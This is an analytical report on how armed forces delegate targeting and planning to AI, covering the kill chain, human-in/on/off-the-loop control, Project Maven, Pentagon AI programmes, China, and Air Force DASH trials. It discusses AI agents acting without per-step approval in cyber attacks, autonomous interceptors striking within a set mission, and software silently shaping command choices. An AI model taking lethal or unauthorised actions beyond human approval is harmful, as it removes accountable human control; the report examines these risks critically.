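# The delegation of military operations to AI and the limits of its readiness for command

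## What it means to delegate a military operation to AI

Delegating a military operation to AI means giving software some of the work of deciding on and carrying out the use of force. The work ranges from picking vehicles out of satellite photographs to drafting a brigade's orders or steering a missile through its last seconds of flight. Decision-support systems, which sort information or recommend options to a person who makes the formal decision, date from the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a survey of military AI by Wood, Robbins and colleagues. Early versions ran on rules that programmers wrote by hand. Developers now train such systems on large amounts of data, which has widened the range of military work that software can attempt.

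### Command, control and the staff

The standard American definition of command and control, given in the U.S. Army's leadership manual *Mission Command* (2019), is the use of authority by a duly appointed commander to direct assigned forces and accomplish a mission. Command is the legal authority to direct forces and the responsibility that comes with it. It belongs to one human being: "an individual person commands, not an organization or a headquarters." Control is the work of keeping forces in line with the commander's intent, such as collecting reports, sending orders and correcting units that deviate from the plan. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, an article from the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, compares the commander to a conductor, who sets the tempo and leaves the notes to the musicians.

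One person cannot direct several thousand soldiers, so a commander has a staff. Staff officers gather reports, estimate what the enemy may do, calculate fuel and travel times, and develop courses of action, which are complete options for carrying out the mission. The commander chooses one, and the staff turns it into orders and tracks what happens. Staff officers can strongly influence a decision without having the authority to make it. Much military AI does this kind of staff work.

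Under mission command, the Army's preferred approach to delegation, commanders state the purpose of an operation and the result they want, and let subordinates decide how to achieve it. The approach comes from Prussian reforms that the German army wrote into its regulations in 1888. It is based on the idea that no headquarters has enough information, soon enough, to make every decision. Commanders should assess a subordinate's ability and experience before delegating authority, provide the information, forces and time the job needs, and keep certain decisions for themselves. According to the Army's manual, commanders can delegate authority, but "they cannot delegate responsibility."

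An AI system does not fit these rules as a human subordinate does. A colonel can judge a captain by years of shared training, and the captain answers to the colonel for how she used her authority. Software has no such history, so evidence of its ability has to come from tests, trials and its record in use. It also cannot answer for its actions, so all of the accountability stays with people.

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2012), an earlier edition of the manual, also distinguished the art of command from the science of control, which bears on AI. It defined the art of command as the creative and skillful use of authority through timely decisions and leadership, and the science of control as the systems and procedures that improve a commander's understanding and help accomplish missions. Movement rates, fuel consumption and weapons effects belong to the science, while the art includes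 deciding how much freedom to give a subordinate or which mistakes to forgive. The Army dropped both phrases as formal terms in 2019, though it still describes command as more art than science and control as the reverse.

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), both writing from the US Army War College, apply the distinction to AI in *AI Command and Staff*. They would let machines strengthen the science while commanders keep the art. This rule is appealing but incomplete. The Army itself holds that control requires some art, because somebody has to judge what subordinates can manage and how much will go wrong. A program may also do a scientific task badly. Wilcox and Metcalf themselves found language models unreliable at calculation and geography, which are among the most scientific parts of staff work. The distinction helps identify work that a commander should not delegate, but it does not show what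 the software can do.

### One target, from detection to damage assessment

The kill chain is the sequence of finding, identifying, tracking, choosing, striking and assessing a target, which American airmen call "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess." The phrase grew out of a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff, who predicted that early in the 21st century it would be possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

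This example is invented, but it follows the procedure in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*. At 2:10 a.m., a coastal radar detects a small object flying low toward a port 90 kilometres away. This is the find step, and the operators pay attention to the object because their commander has told them which approaches to watch. In the fix step, they use other sensors to establish where and what it is. The Air Force distinguishes three levels of identification: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type it is; and, where possible, the intent behind it. The object sends no friendly identification signal. An infrared camera shows the outline of a propeller-driven attack drone, and the drone is heading for the port's fuel tanks. At 180 kilometres an hour, it is half an hour away.

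Operators now have to track the drone continuously. If they lose it behind a headland, they return to the fix step, or perhaps to the find step. The target step is often the longest. Staff officers decide what effect they want and compare the available means: a fighter already in the air, a gun battery at the harbour and a jammer. They check the rules of engagement (the directives on when and how forces may fight), the law of war, the no-strike list, the position of friendly aircraft and the likely harm to civilians. A ferry terminal stands beside the fuel tanks, so they choose the fighter, which can shoot the drone down over open water, although this takes the fighter off another patrol. Then they ask for approval from whoever holds the authority to engage. In the engage step, the crew confirms once more that the target is hostile, and the pilot receives the order and fires. In the assess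 step, operators quickly look for the drone on radar and camera because they may need a second shot.

People had made several of the most important choices before the radar picked up anything: which port to defend, under what rules, and who could approve a shot. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study from the Stockholm conflict research institute SIPRI (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), describes an attack as part of a longer cycle that runs from overall goals through target lists and the mission itself to assessment. Blanchard and Bruun observe that a decision to use force can originate at any stage before assessment.

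Speed adds risk to this procedure even without AI. The U.S. Air Force wants crews to run steps in parallel where they can, but warns that a compressed decision leaves less time for coordination and so raises the risk of friendly fire, civilian deaths and wasted attacks. Software that shortens the procedure reduces those risks only if people use the time it saves for checking.

### The steps of delegation

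Suppose the air-defence command at the port hands the chain over to AI a little at a time, starting with sorting data. Software screens the radar returns and camera images, removes birds and weather, and shows the operator four contacts instead of four hundred. People still identify the target, choose the weapon, approve the shot and fire. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, an essay from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2025) would give systems more latitude for such work but require immediate human approval for designating and engaging targets. That seems right as a default, but sorting carries risks too. Wood and colleagues point out that a system that only processes intelligence can make the same mistake as one that nominates targets, and just as badly; the difference is how people use the output. If the software labels a light aircraft as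 a drone, that label is passed down the chain, and the operator never looks at the 396 contacts the software removed.

When software recommends, it ranks the drone as the most urgent threat and proposes the fighter, and a person weighs the advice and decides. Blanchard and Bruun call the risk here indirect, because a false output does harm only when somebody acts on it. Preventing that harm depends on whether the person can challenge the recommendation. Automation bias makes this harder, because people tend to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. The software also influences the decision through the options it displays, since an option missing from the screen is hard to choose. Project Ploughshares describes a commander who stays "nominally in charge" while working within limits that the machine has shaped.

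Delegation goes further when software drafts plans and orders. The software writes a whole engagement order, or a battalion's plan with its routes, timings and fuel, and an officer edits and signs it. While a recommendation can be a single claim, a plan contains hundreds of small choices, many of them unstated, and an officer who checks them all carefully may use up much of the time the draft saved.

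In all of this a person remains in the loop, meaning that the person must approve each attack. The term comes from debates about weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of the US Congress, explains how it fits the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. The policy classifies weapons by the human operator's role, with little regard to how sophisticated the machine is. A person can therefore be "in the loop" regardless of how much they know. The term applies equally to an officer who has studied the radar picture for twenty minutes and to one who has just pressed a button under an order that software wrote.

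A supervised system selects and attacks targets itself while a person "on the loop" watches and can stop it. The American Patriot air-defence missile system needs only a change of mode to work this way. In manual mode, the operator engages the target that the system has detected and selected; in "auto-fire" mode, Blanchard and Bruun note, the same system engages it independently. The operator's job changes from deciding to vetoing, and a veto works only if the operator notices the error in time. There is plenty of time when a drone is half an hour away but almost none when a missile is forty seconds away, and the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing.

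At the last step, the system acts within a set mission without approval. People set the type of target, the area and the period, launch the system, and take no further part, which puts them off the loop (American documents usually say "out of the loop"). Over the port, the command might send up interceptor drones to destroy any attack drone of a given class above a given stretch of sea until four o'clock. The system can now cause harm directly. If a light aircraft matches the profile, the interceptors will attack it unless something prevents them, so people have to judge beforehand whether the profile, the area and the hours are tight enough. Wood and colleagues distinguish "last mile" autonomy from full mission autonomy. In the first, more modest form, a weapon finishes an attack that people have closely defined or carries on after it loses contact with them. In the second, a system receives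 a broad goal and works out its own plan of attack.

A single machine can be at several of these steps at once. For example, it may navigate without human approval but need a person's consent to fire. Annett and Giordano therefore ask people who call a system autonomous to state which of its functions are autonomous and within what limits.

### Handing over tasks and handing over command

Each of those steps delegates tasks rather than command, which includes setting the aims, committing forces, accepting risk to soldiers and civilians, and answering for the result. At the port, people decided that the fuel tanks were worth defending, took a fighter off its patrol, which left another area thinly covered, and judged how much danger to the ferry terminal was tolerable. If the supposed drone turns out to have been a light aircraft flown by a student pilot, somebody will have to face the inquiry.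 The interceptors could carry out the entire kill chain without making any of these decisions or being accountable for them.

The reverse can also happen, and it is easier to miss. Planning software might draft a plan that moves an air-defence battery from a town to an airfield because the airfield scores higher. The software has only drafted the plan, but the plan determines who will bear the risk, and if the officer who signs it does not notice, no one has exercised command over that choice. Wilcox and Metcalf ask what happens when a tactical initiative in effect replaces the commander's assigned goals, or needs resources from the reserves or a neighbouring unit. These two conditions are good tests of whether a task has come to include command decisions.

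People often conflate two arguments for keeping command in human hands. The first is about ability. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that commanders face situations without precedent, and that models that work from patterns in past data cannot reason about them. They call their own evidence anecdotal, and they gathered it in 2025 with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have far surpassed, so this argument may weaken as models improve. The second is about accountability. Armed forces assign legal authority and responsibility to a person. Even a system that planned better than every general would have no rank and could not be tried in court, so better models do not weaken this argument. However, it only requires a person to answer for the decision and does not ensure that the person's judgment improves it.

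### Three kinds of AI

How much a commander can sensibly delegate also depends on the software. Wood and colleagues want people to stop arguing about "AI" in general, because criticism of one system often does not apply to another. For example, a face-recognition program may work worse for some ethnic groups than for others, whereas a program that transcribes intercepted radio speech may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious.

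Image recognition programs learn from large sets of labelled pictures. For each new picture, they return a label, a location and usually a confidence score. They do this one narrow task very fast, and testers can count their errors on pictures whose contents they know. The typical failure is a wrong label, especially when snow, camouflage or an odd angle makes the scene unlike the training pictures, and the confidence score may stay high even then. Training sets can sound larger than they are. The makers of South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile trained its algorithm on more than 800,000 frames, which Wood and colleagues convert into less than ten hours of film. The conversion is a little unfair, since well-chosen stills hold more variety than film, but the number of frames doesn't show how many kinds of terrain, weather and vehicle the training covered.

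Language models learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next, which lets them answer questions, summarise reports and draft orders. These tasks seldom have one correct output to test against. Wilcox and Metcalf report that, in experiments with staff officers at the Army War College, the models lacked reliable calculation, real geographical reasoning and dependable memory beyond the text they could hold at one time. Newer models calculate much better, but a plan that ignores a fuel limit can still be as fluent and orderly as one that respects it. An officer will find the error only by knowing the limit and looking for it.

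AI agents are models with tools and memory that pursue a goal through many steps without instruction at each one. An agent defending the port might query the radar database, redirect a camera, estimate the drone's arrival and message the fighter squadron. It can fail by taking an action nobody authorised as well as by writing something wrong, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. If each step succeeds 99 times in 100, independently of the others, a run of fifty steps finishes without an error only about 60 per cent of the time. Agents that catch their own mistakes will do better. Wilcox and Metcalf call the use of machines that make staff decisions on their own in pursuit of an objective "agentic staff processing". They object that it strings together tasks the models could not yet do reliably one at a time.

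Military products often combine these kinds of AI. MetaConstellation, a data platform from the American company Palantir, has image models that detect vehicles and structures, and language software that lets users ask questions in plain English. The language software can present an uncertain label from a photograph to an officer as if it were certain.

Evidence therefore cannot settle a question as broad as whether armed forces should use AI. It is better to ask which steps the evidence supports delegating, to which kind of system, and under what human control. These steps range from sorting data to acting within a set mission. Human control here means that people have the knowledge, time, authority and means to direct, refuse or stop a system's use of force, and to answer for it.

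## What armed forces say they have handed to AI

Armed forces describe their use of AI in strategy memos, testimony, budget requests and press releases. These documents are good evidence of what leaders intend, how much money they commit and what formal limits they set, but poor evidence of how well the systems perform, because the officials who write them usually run the programmes and have to defend the budgets. They also contain almost nothing about what operators do with the systems. The United States publishes far more of this material than any other country, and its best-documented programme is Project Maven.

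### Project Maven from drone video to command platform

Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, founded Project Maven in April 2017 because American drones were filming more than anyone could watch. Analysts spent sixteen-hour days watching video feeds for small anomalies, according to Cameron Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), testimony to a House subcommittee. Stanley once led Maven and now heads the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Maven's engineers trained image recognition models to scan the feeds and alert an analyst when an object of interest appeared. This delegated the sorting of footage to software, while people still looked at whatever it flagged and decided what it meant.

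Google supplied some of the early technology but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main industrial partner. The project's aims had also begun to widen. Its founding director, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, later estimated that analysts had spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A better detector would do little to help analysts who worked that way. Stanley told Congress that the best image models "mean nothing inside a broken workflow" of slides and disconnected screens, so the team built the Maven Smart System, software for the whole job of choosing and striking targets.

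Accounts of Maven's official status can be confusing because the Pentagon has handled two parts of it separately. In 2022 it split the work between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced the image models, and the CDAO, which paid for the Smart System's licences. According to a Palantir press release quoted by DefenseScoop (2026), the agency's part became a programme of record in 2023, meaning a formally approved purchase with its own place in the budget. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to give the Smart System the same status by the end of September and moved its oversight to the CDAO.

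Palantir's first contract for the Smart System, in May 2024, had a ceiling of $480 million over five years. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). The budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for the Smart System and a related platform, the Joint Fires Network. The government may spend less than the ceiling, and Congress can cut the request, but the sums make it unlikely that the Pentagon sees the system as an experiment it might quietly drop.

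The number of users has grown about as quickly. The system had more than 20,000 in May 2025, about 50,000 by January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official's remarks reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Stanley's testimony in May put the figure at "over 50 thousand", which was probably already out of date. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps widened its licensing in October. The platform now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley: Pentagon Finding More Uses for Maven* (Edwards, 2026), and the published totals do not separate users who work on targeting from those who do not.

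### How the Maven Smart System works

The software first combines drone video, satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted signals and documents into one map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was drawing on 179 data sources in 2024. Previously, analysts consulted eight or nine separate systems and sometimes carried printouts between terminals.

Next it nominates targets. Image models search the feeds and put yellow boxes around objects that may be targets, while blue boxes mark friendly forces and no-strike areas. A user can confirm or correct each label. In a public demonstration in March 2026, Stanley turned a mark on the map into a formal "detection" with what he described as "left click, right click, left click", and sent it to a targeting queue.

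The software then matches weapons to targets. A recommendation algorithm lists the aircraft and other weapons within reach and ranks them by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user compares these courses of action, picks one and orders the strike from the same screen, then watches the result through the same sensor feeds. Almost the entire kill chain, from finding a target to assessing the strike, can therefore run through one program, though a person has to move each target from one step to the next.

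Language models came later. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the geospatial agency, said they help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, develop courses of action and find patterns across thousands of detections. Palantir's tools also let users ask questions about documents they have uploaded and build their own assistants. An analyst can check a vehicle label against the picture, but may have no way to check an interpretation of an enemy commander's intent until the commander acts. In September 2025 the agency's director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026.

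Maven sorts, recommends and drafts, and a person approves each strike. Its screens let users check labels, but they don't show whether users do so carefully under pressure, with hundreds of labels waiting. The screens therefore don't support CSIS's inference that the system can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality".

The best public evidence of Maven's productivity has a similar limit, because it comes from exercises rather than war. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the system to match the performance of the American targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, widely considered the most efficient in US military history. The corps needed about 20 people, while the earlier cell had used more than 2,000. Even with that limit, the saving in labour is large, but it also leaves far fewer people to notice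 a mistake.

Outsiders have trouble learning more. When DefenseScoop asked the eleven US combatant commands about the move to a programme of record, a few expressed confidence and most declined to comment or referred the questions to the Pentagon, which cited operational security. A former senior defence official told the outlet that Stanley's demonstration was an "extended Palantir commercial" that left out much of what the platform does. The official also rejected many viewers' conclusion that AI was running the war with Iran.

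### The AI Acceleration Strategy

Maven became the model for a much broader programme. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memo that commits the department to becoming an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). It establishes seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration to users within six months. The table combines the memo's descriptions with those of the CDAO and Stanley, and places each project on the steps of delegation.

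| Project | Official purpose | Step of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI, including "semi-autonomous" drone swarms | Supervised action, perhaps action within a set mission |
| Agent Network | AI agents for battle management and decision support | Sorting and recommending, perhaps drafting plans |
| Ender's Foundry | Simulations for developing tactics and training people to work with machines | None in combat |
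| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" | Sorting and drafting, in weapons development |
| Project Grant | Moving deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure" | Too vague to place |
| GenAI.mil | Commercial language models for all three million staff | Mostly drafting |
| Enterprise Agents | Methods for building agents that do office work | Drafting, and acting within administrative systems |

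Swarm Forge could take delegation furthest, but its description is one of the least specific. "Semi-autonomous" could mean a person approves every attack, or only chooses the area and lets the drones do the rest. Stanley told Congress that his office was testing the project with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, one of several Pentagon bodies that work on drones.

Hegseth has since proposed to unite those bodies under an Autonomous Warfare Command. It will be an ordinary headquarters under a four-star officer, responsible for getting unmanned systems built and into use. An internal memo of 30 November 2026 sets 1 October 2027 as the date for its first operational capability, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Congress must authorise a new combatant command.

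In the January strategy, under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also created a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He listed test and evaluation among the possible barriers. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review.

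He also told the CDAO to measure how fast the projects deploy their systems, how much people use them and how they affect missions, and said that usage and effect should largely decide future funding. Usage is much easier to measure than effect. A program that staff open every day because their superiors expect it would score well on usage, whether or not it improved their decisions.

The memo also changes the formal limits on military AI. It directs officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services within 180 days, so that suppliers cannot forbid uses that the law allows. This led to a dispute with Anthropic, whose Claude model then provided Maven's language functions. Anthropic refused to drop terms that restricted Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, Anthropic went to court,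 and SpaceX, OpenAI and Google agreed to supply models for classified networks. Under contracts with the new wording, the only remaining limits are the law and the Department's own policies, which it can rewrite.

### Agent Network and the move to agents

Agent Network is the project closest to command. Hegseth's memo gives its scope as AI-enabled battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The Department described the project more narrowly at its launch on 25 June 2026. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says that agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". It adds that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every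 decision. The CDAO leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The named contractors are Palantir and Lumbra, a smaller company that makes software for coordinating agents.

That sentence sets a clear formal limit on strikes but is less clear about selection, because the agents determine which developments and responses reach the commander, much as the port's software determined which radar contacts the operator saw. With Maven, by contrast, an analyst starts from a map and can see objects that the software has not marked. The Department also promises rigorous testing and oversight of Agent Network but describes neither.

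People inside and outside the government have doubts about Agent Network. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, who had argued a year earlier that some tasks are beyond language models in principle. A model performs a limited amount of computation for each token (a word or piece of a word). Sikka reasoned that if a task needs more computation than this, the model cannot do it correctly and will make something up. The argument is sound for a model working alone, but an agent can pass a hard calculation to an ordinary program, so the same limit may not apply to Agent Network.

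A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the project told Defense One that many offices were enthusiastically building agents, but that keeping track of how each one performs is a major challenge and governing them all will be nearly impossible. This casts doubt on the accountability that the press release promises, though it is one anonymous person's opinion.

US European Command is planning an "Agentic Warfighting" initiative for its whole headquarters. Stanley's testimony gives it only one sentence, which mentions "enhanced decision-making and process automation". That is too little detail to tell whether the agents will handle office administration or draft campaign plans. The command has already used Maven to build what he calls the Decision Advantage Environment, which replaces its older shared map of the battlefield.

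Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" an entire protection team made up of agents, with roles such as network analyst, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), another DefenseScoop report. Citing documents obtained by The Intercept, Biddle (2026) reports in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* that the military is also trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack its adversaries. Breaking into a network takes a long series of actions, each depending on the last, and requiring a person to approve every one would remove most of the advantage of using an agent. American forces may therefore let agents act, rather than only advise, in cyber operations first.

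### GenAI.mil and the everyday use of language models

Most people in the Department of War who use AI do so for office work. GenAI.mil, which gives military and civilian staff access to commercial language models, opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini (Department of War, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). Grok and ChatGPT followed in August 2026. Users can also build agents without writing code. The Department's *Launch of Agent Designer* gives modest examples: writing after-action reports, turning images into memos and analysing financial data.

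Official figures for GenAI.mil show very fast growth but are hard to reconcile. Stanley's testimony of 14 May 2026 gave 1.2 million users, although Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026) had reported more than 1.3 million ten days earlier. The CDAO (2026) announced over 1.6 million in June. According to Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (2026), a senior official said on 22 September that 1.7 million people had used the platform, about half a million of them almost daily. Two days later, Graham (2026) reported a higher weekly figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The platform can hardly have had more users in a week than in its whole history, so at least one official was counting something else or using an old number.

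The agents are even harder to count. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2026) that staff had built over 103,000 by mid-April, but a month later Stanley reported that the platform had deployed "over 60,000". Perhaps people build many agents that they never use. The April figures suggest this, because the agents averaged only about 180,000 sessions a week, where one session is one person using one agent once. That is fewer than two sessions per agent, and a few popular agents probably account for a large share of them.

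Office software can also affect operations. Stanley said that some agents give real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict. A Pentagon official told the Washington Examiner that the 18th Airborne Corps had used generative AI to write corps and division orders for operations in Latin America in about six weeks, work that usually takes nine to twelve months. If that is accurate, a headquarters has already had software draft its orders, which goes well beyond sorting and recommending. The official did not say how good the orders were or how heavily officers had to revise them. The Department also plans to put the newest models on its secret and top-secret networks, where it does most of its operational planning.

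### NATO and Britain

Allied forces are buying similar systems. In March 2025 NATO's Communications and Information Agency completed the purchase of a version of Maven for Allied Command Operations, which directs the alliance's military operations. The system's stated uses are targeting, planning, combining intelligence and speeding up decisions, so it covers the same steps of delegation as the American original.

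The British government announced in 2025 that it would spend more than £1 billion on a "digital targeting web", due in 2027. The web is supposed to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services, so that a ship or satellite could detect a threat and an F-35, a drone or a cyber unit could deal with it. In September 2025 the government announced a partnership with Palantir on AI for decision-making and targeting, worth up to £750 million over five years. These are plans, but they suggest that several allied headquarters will depend on one company's software and so may share its faults.

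### The officials' case for speed and scale

Officials' first argument for using AI is the amount of data. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, and the Pentagon collects far more than Maxar. Stanley said in his March demonstration that people are also poor observers because they "get lazy, they get tired, they get distracted, they miss things". He told Congress that expanding an operation in Iraq or Afghanistan meant adding people, and that AI removes that constraint. He cited as proof the war with Iran, in which US forces struck about 13,000 targets with Maven's help.

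The other argument for using AI is competition. Hegseth told senators in April 2026 that the United States would gain an edge by using AI to respond faster than its adversaries, and that it had to keep that edge, according to the Washington Examiner. Stanley responded to calls from outside the Department to slow AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to Graham's report. Officials add that they can act faster without losing control. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Hegseth said at the same hearing.

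Elise Annett, a research fellow at the US National Defense University, makes the most developed version of this argument in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (2026). She contends that combat across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace now moves too fast for unaided human minds, so commanders need ways to exercise "human authority at machine speed". She would let the human's role change during a conflict. Humans would approve decisions that commit a country to a course of action or risk escalation, supervise where speed matters more, and influence the system's goals and thresholds throughout.

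The argument from data is strong, but it mainly supports using AI for sorting. Nobody can watch 85 years of pictures, and an imperfect filter is better than leaving them unseen. The argument gives much less support to software that recommends a strike or drafts a plan, because a shortage of people to look at the data was never the main difficulty there. The argument from competition depends on the faster side winning, which happens only if its decisions are good enough and slow decisions were what held it back. If supplies can't keep up, faster targeting only uses up ammunition sooner, and Stanley himself said in September that the military was "really good" at tactical uses of AI but not at connecting its supply chains for a war lasting months.

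Annett's scheme is hard to apply in a crisis, when tempo and the risk of escalation tend to rise together. Under her rule, the faster tempo would call for looser human control and the greater risk for closer control, so someone would have to decide quickly which mattered more.

### China's programme and Chinese doubts about AI command

When American officials refer to a competitor, they usually mean China. Stanley cited unnamed experts who put the Chinese state's investment in energy and computing for AI at $150 billion to $300 billion over recent decades. This infrastructure spending reveals little about what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has delegated to AI. The PLA publishes nothing comparable to Maven's contract ceilings and user counts, so outsiders depend on its doctrine, journals and procurement notices.

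In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government wrote that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Chinese strategists describe war as passing from a mechanised stage to an "informatised" one, built on networks, and then to an "intelligentised" one, in which the side with better algorithms understands and decides faster. According to the Pentagon's annual reports on China, the PLA's concept of multi-domain precision warfare would use big data and AI to find weak points in an opponent's forces and strike them. Elsa Kania, in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), found PLA writers who expected combat eventually to become too fast for human minds to follow, which is very close to Annett's premise.

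The PLA's purchases have been more practical. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University, covers 343 AI-related contracts from 2020. The PLA was buying software for intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance and information warfare, as well as navigation and target recognition for unmanned vehicles. Much of this software sorts information, as the early Maven did, although target recognition on board a vehicle can also become part of an autonomous weapon. Procurement notices leave out secret contracts, and a contract does not prove that a unit ever used the product.

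Chinese specialists are often less confident about military AI than the doctrine. Sam Bresnick, also of Georgetown, read dozens of their journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The writers worried that the PLA lacked good military data, reliable networks and adequate ways of testing AI, and some questioned whether anyone should trust such systems in combat. The articles predate today's models, and specialists who want research money have a reason to emphasize shortcomings. Still, the PLA last fought a major war in 1979, and better models alone will not make up for its lack of combat data.

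Handing over command also faces a political obstacle in China. In 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that researchers at the PLA's Joint Operations College had built a virtual commander, which took the part of the senior human commander in large computer war games, but had kept it in the laboratory. The Chinese Communist Party insists on absolute control of the armed forces, and PLA commanders share authority with political commissars who answer to the party. A program that issued orders in the field would be incompatible with that arrangement.

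## Trials of AI planning tools against military staffs

The US Air Force compares AI planning tools with its own people in a series of trials called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week round, software developers watch battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, and then build a tool for one narrow part of their job. The results come mainly from press releases and remarks by officers who run the trials, and these give headline numbers with very little detail on how they were obtained.

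### DASH-1 and DASH-2

DASH-1, in April 2025, tested software for deciding how to respond when something appears on the map. American and Canadian battle managers had to work out which actions, such as an attack, a rescue or a resupply, were possible, permitted and desirable. They ran one scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with software from four companies and a military coding team. With the software, average decision time fell to about a seventh, according to Henley's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025), an official release. The tools produced three times as many valid solutions, with an error rate about the same as people's. Because the crews worked unaided first, practice may account for some of the gain in speed, but it is unlikely to account for all of it.

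In July 2025, DASH-2 moved on to matching weapons to targets, using tools built by six companies and a military team. Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that leads the trials, told reporters that September that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software was 400 times faster per option.

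Claude added that some of the software's options would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for a target under cloud. This error is harder to catch than an obviously absurd plan, such as sending tanks on an air mission, because the officer has to know how the sensor works and look up the weather.

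The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* gave a more favourable account, describing the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". That can be true even if Claude is right, since people also produce plans that would fail. The release gives no accuracy figure for people, and its only figures for software concern one tool, whose recommendations were 70 per cent valid and would have been more than 90 per cent valid with one change to the algorithm.

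The eight-second figure also excludes the time needed to check the options. If an officer spends 90 seconds on each, checking ten takes 15 minutes, which removes nearly all of the time saved. Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. No crew can review that many, so software would have to rank them and show only the top few, and the ranking would determine much of the choice.

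### DASH-3 and the 97 per cent

DASH-3, held in September 2025, set the harder task of generating whole courses of action. Seven teams, again six from industry and one military, built the tools, and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software produced plans in under a minute and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

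That comparison sets the best of several tools against the typical result for people, and picking a winner after the test inflates its score. Suppose seven tools were equally good, each producing a workable plan 85 per cent of the time, and judges scored twenty plans from each. Luck alone would raise the top tool's score to about 95 per cent on average. But luck can't explain the whole gap, because seven tools that were no better than the crews would produce a top score of around 63 per cent in the same hypothetical test. The Air Force could find out how much of the gap is due to luck by testing the winning tool on new problems and reporting the other tools' scores.

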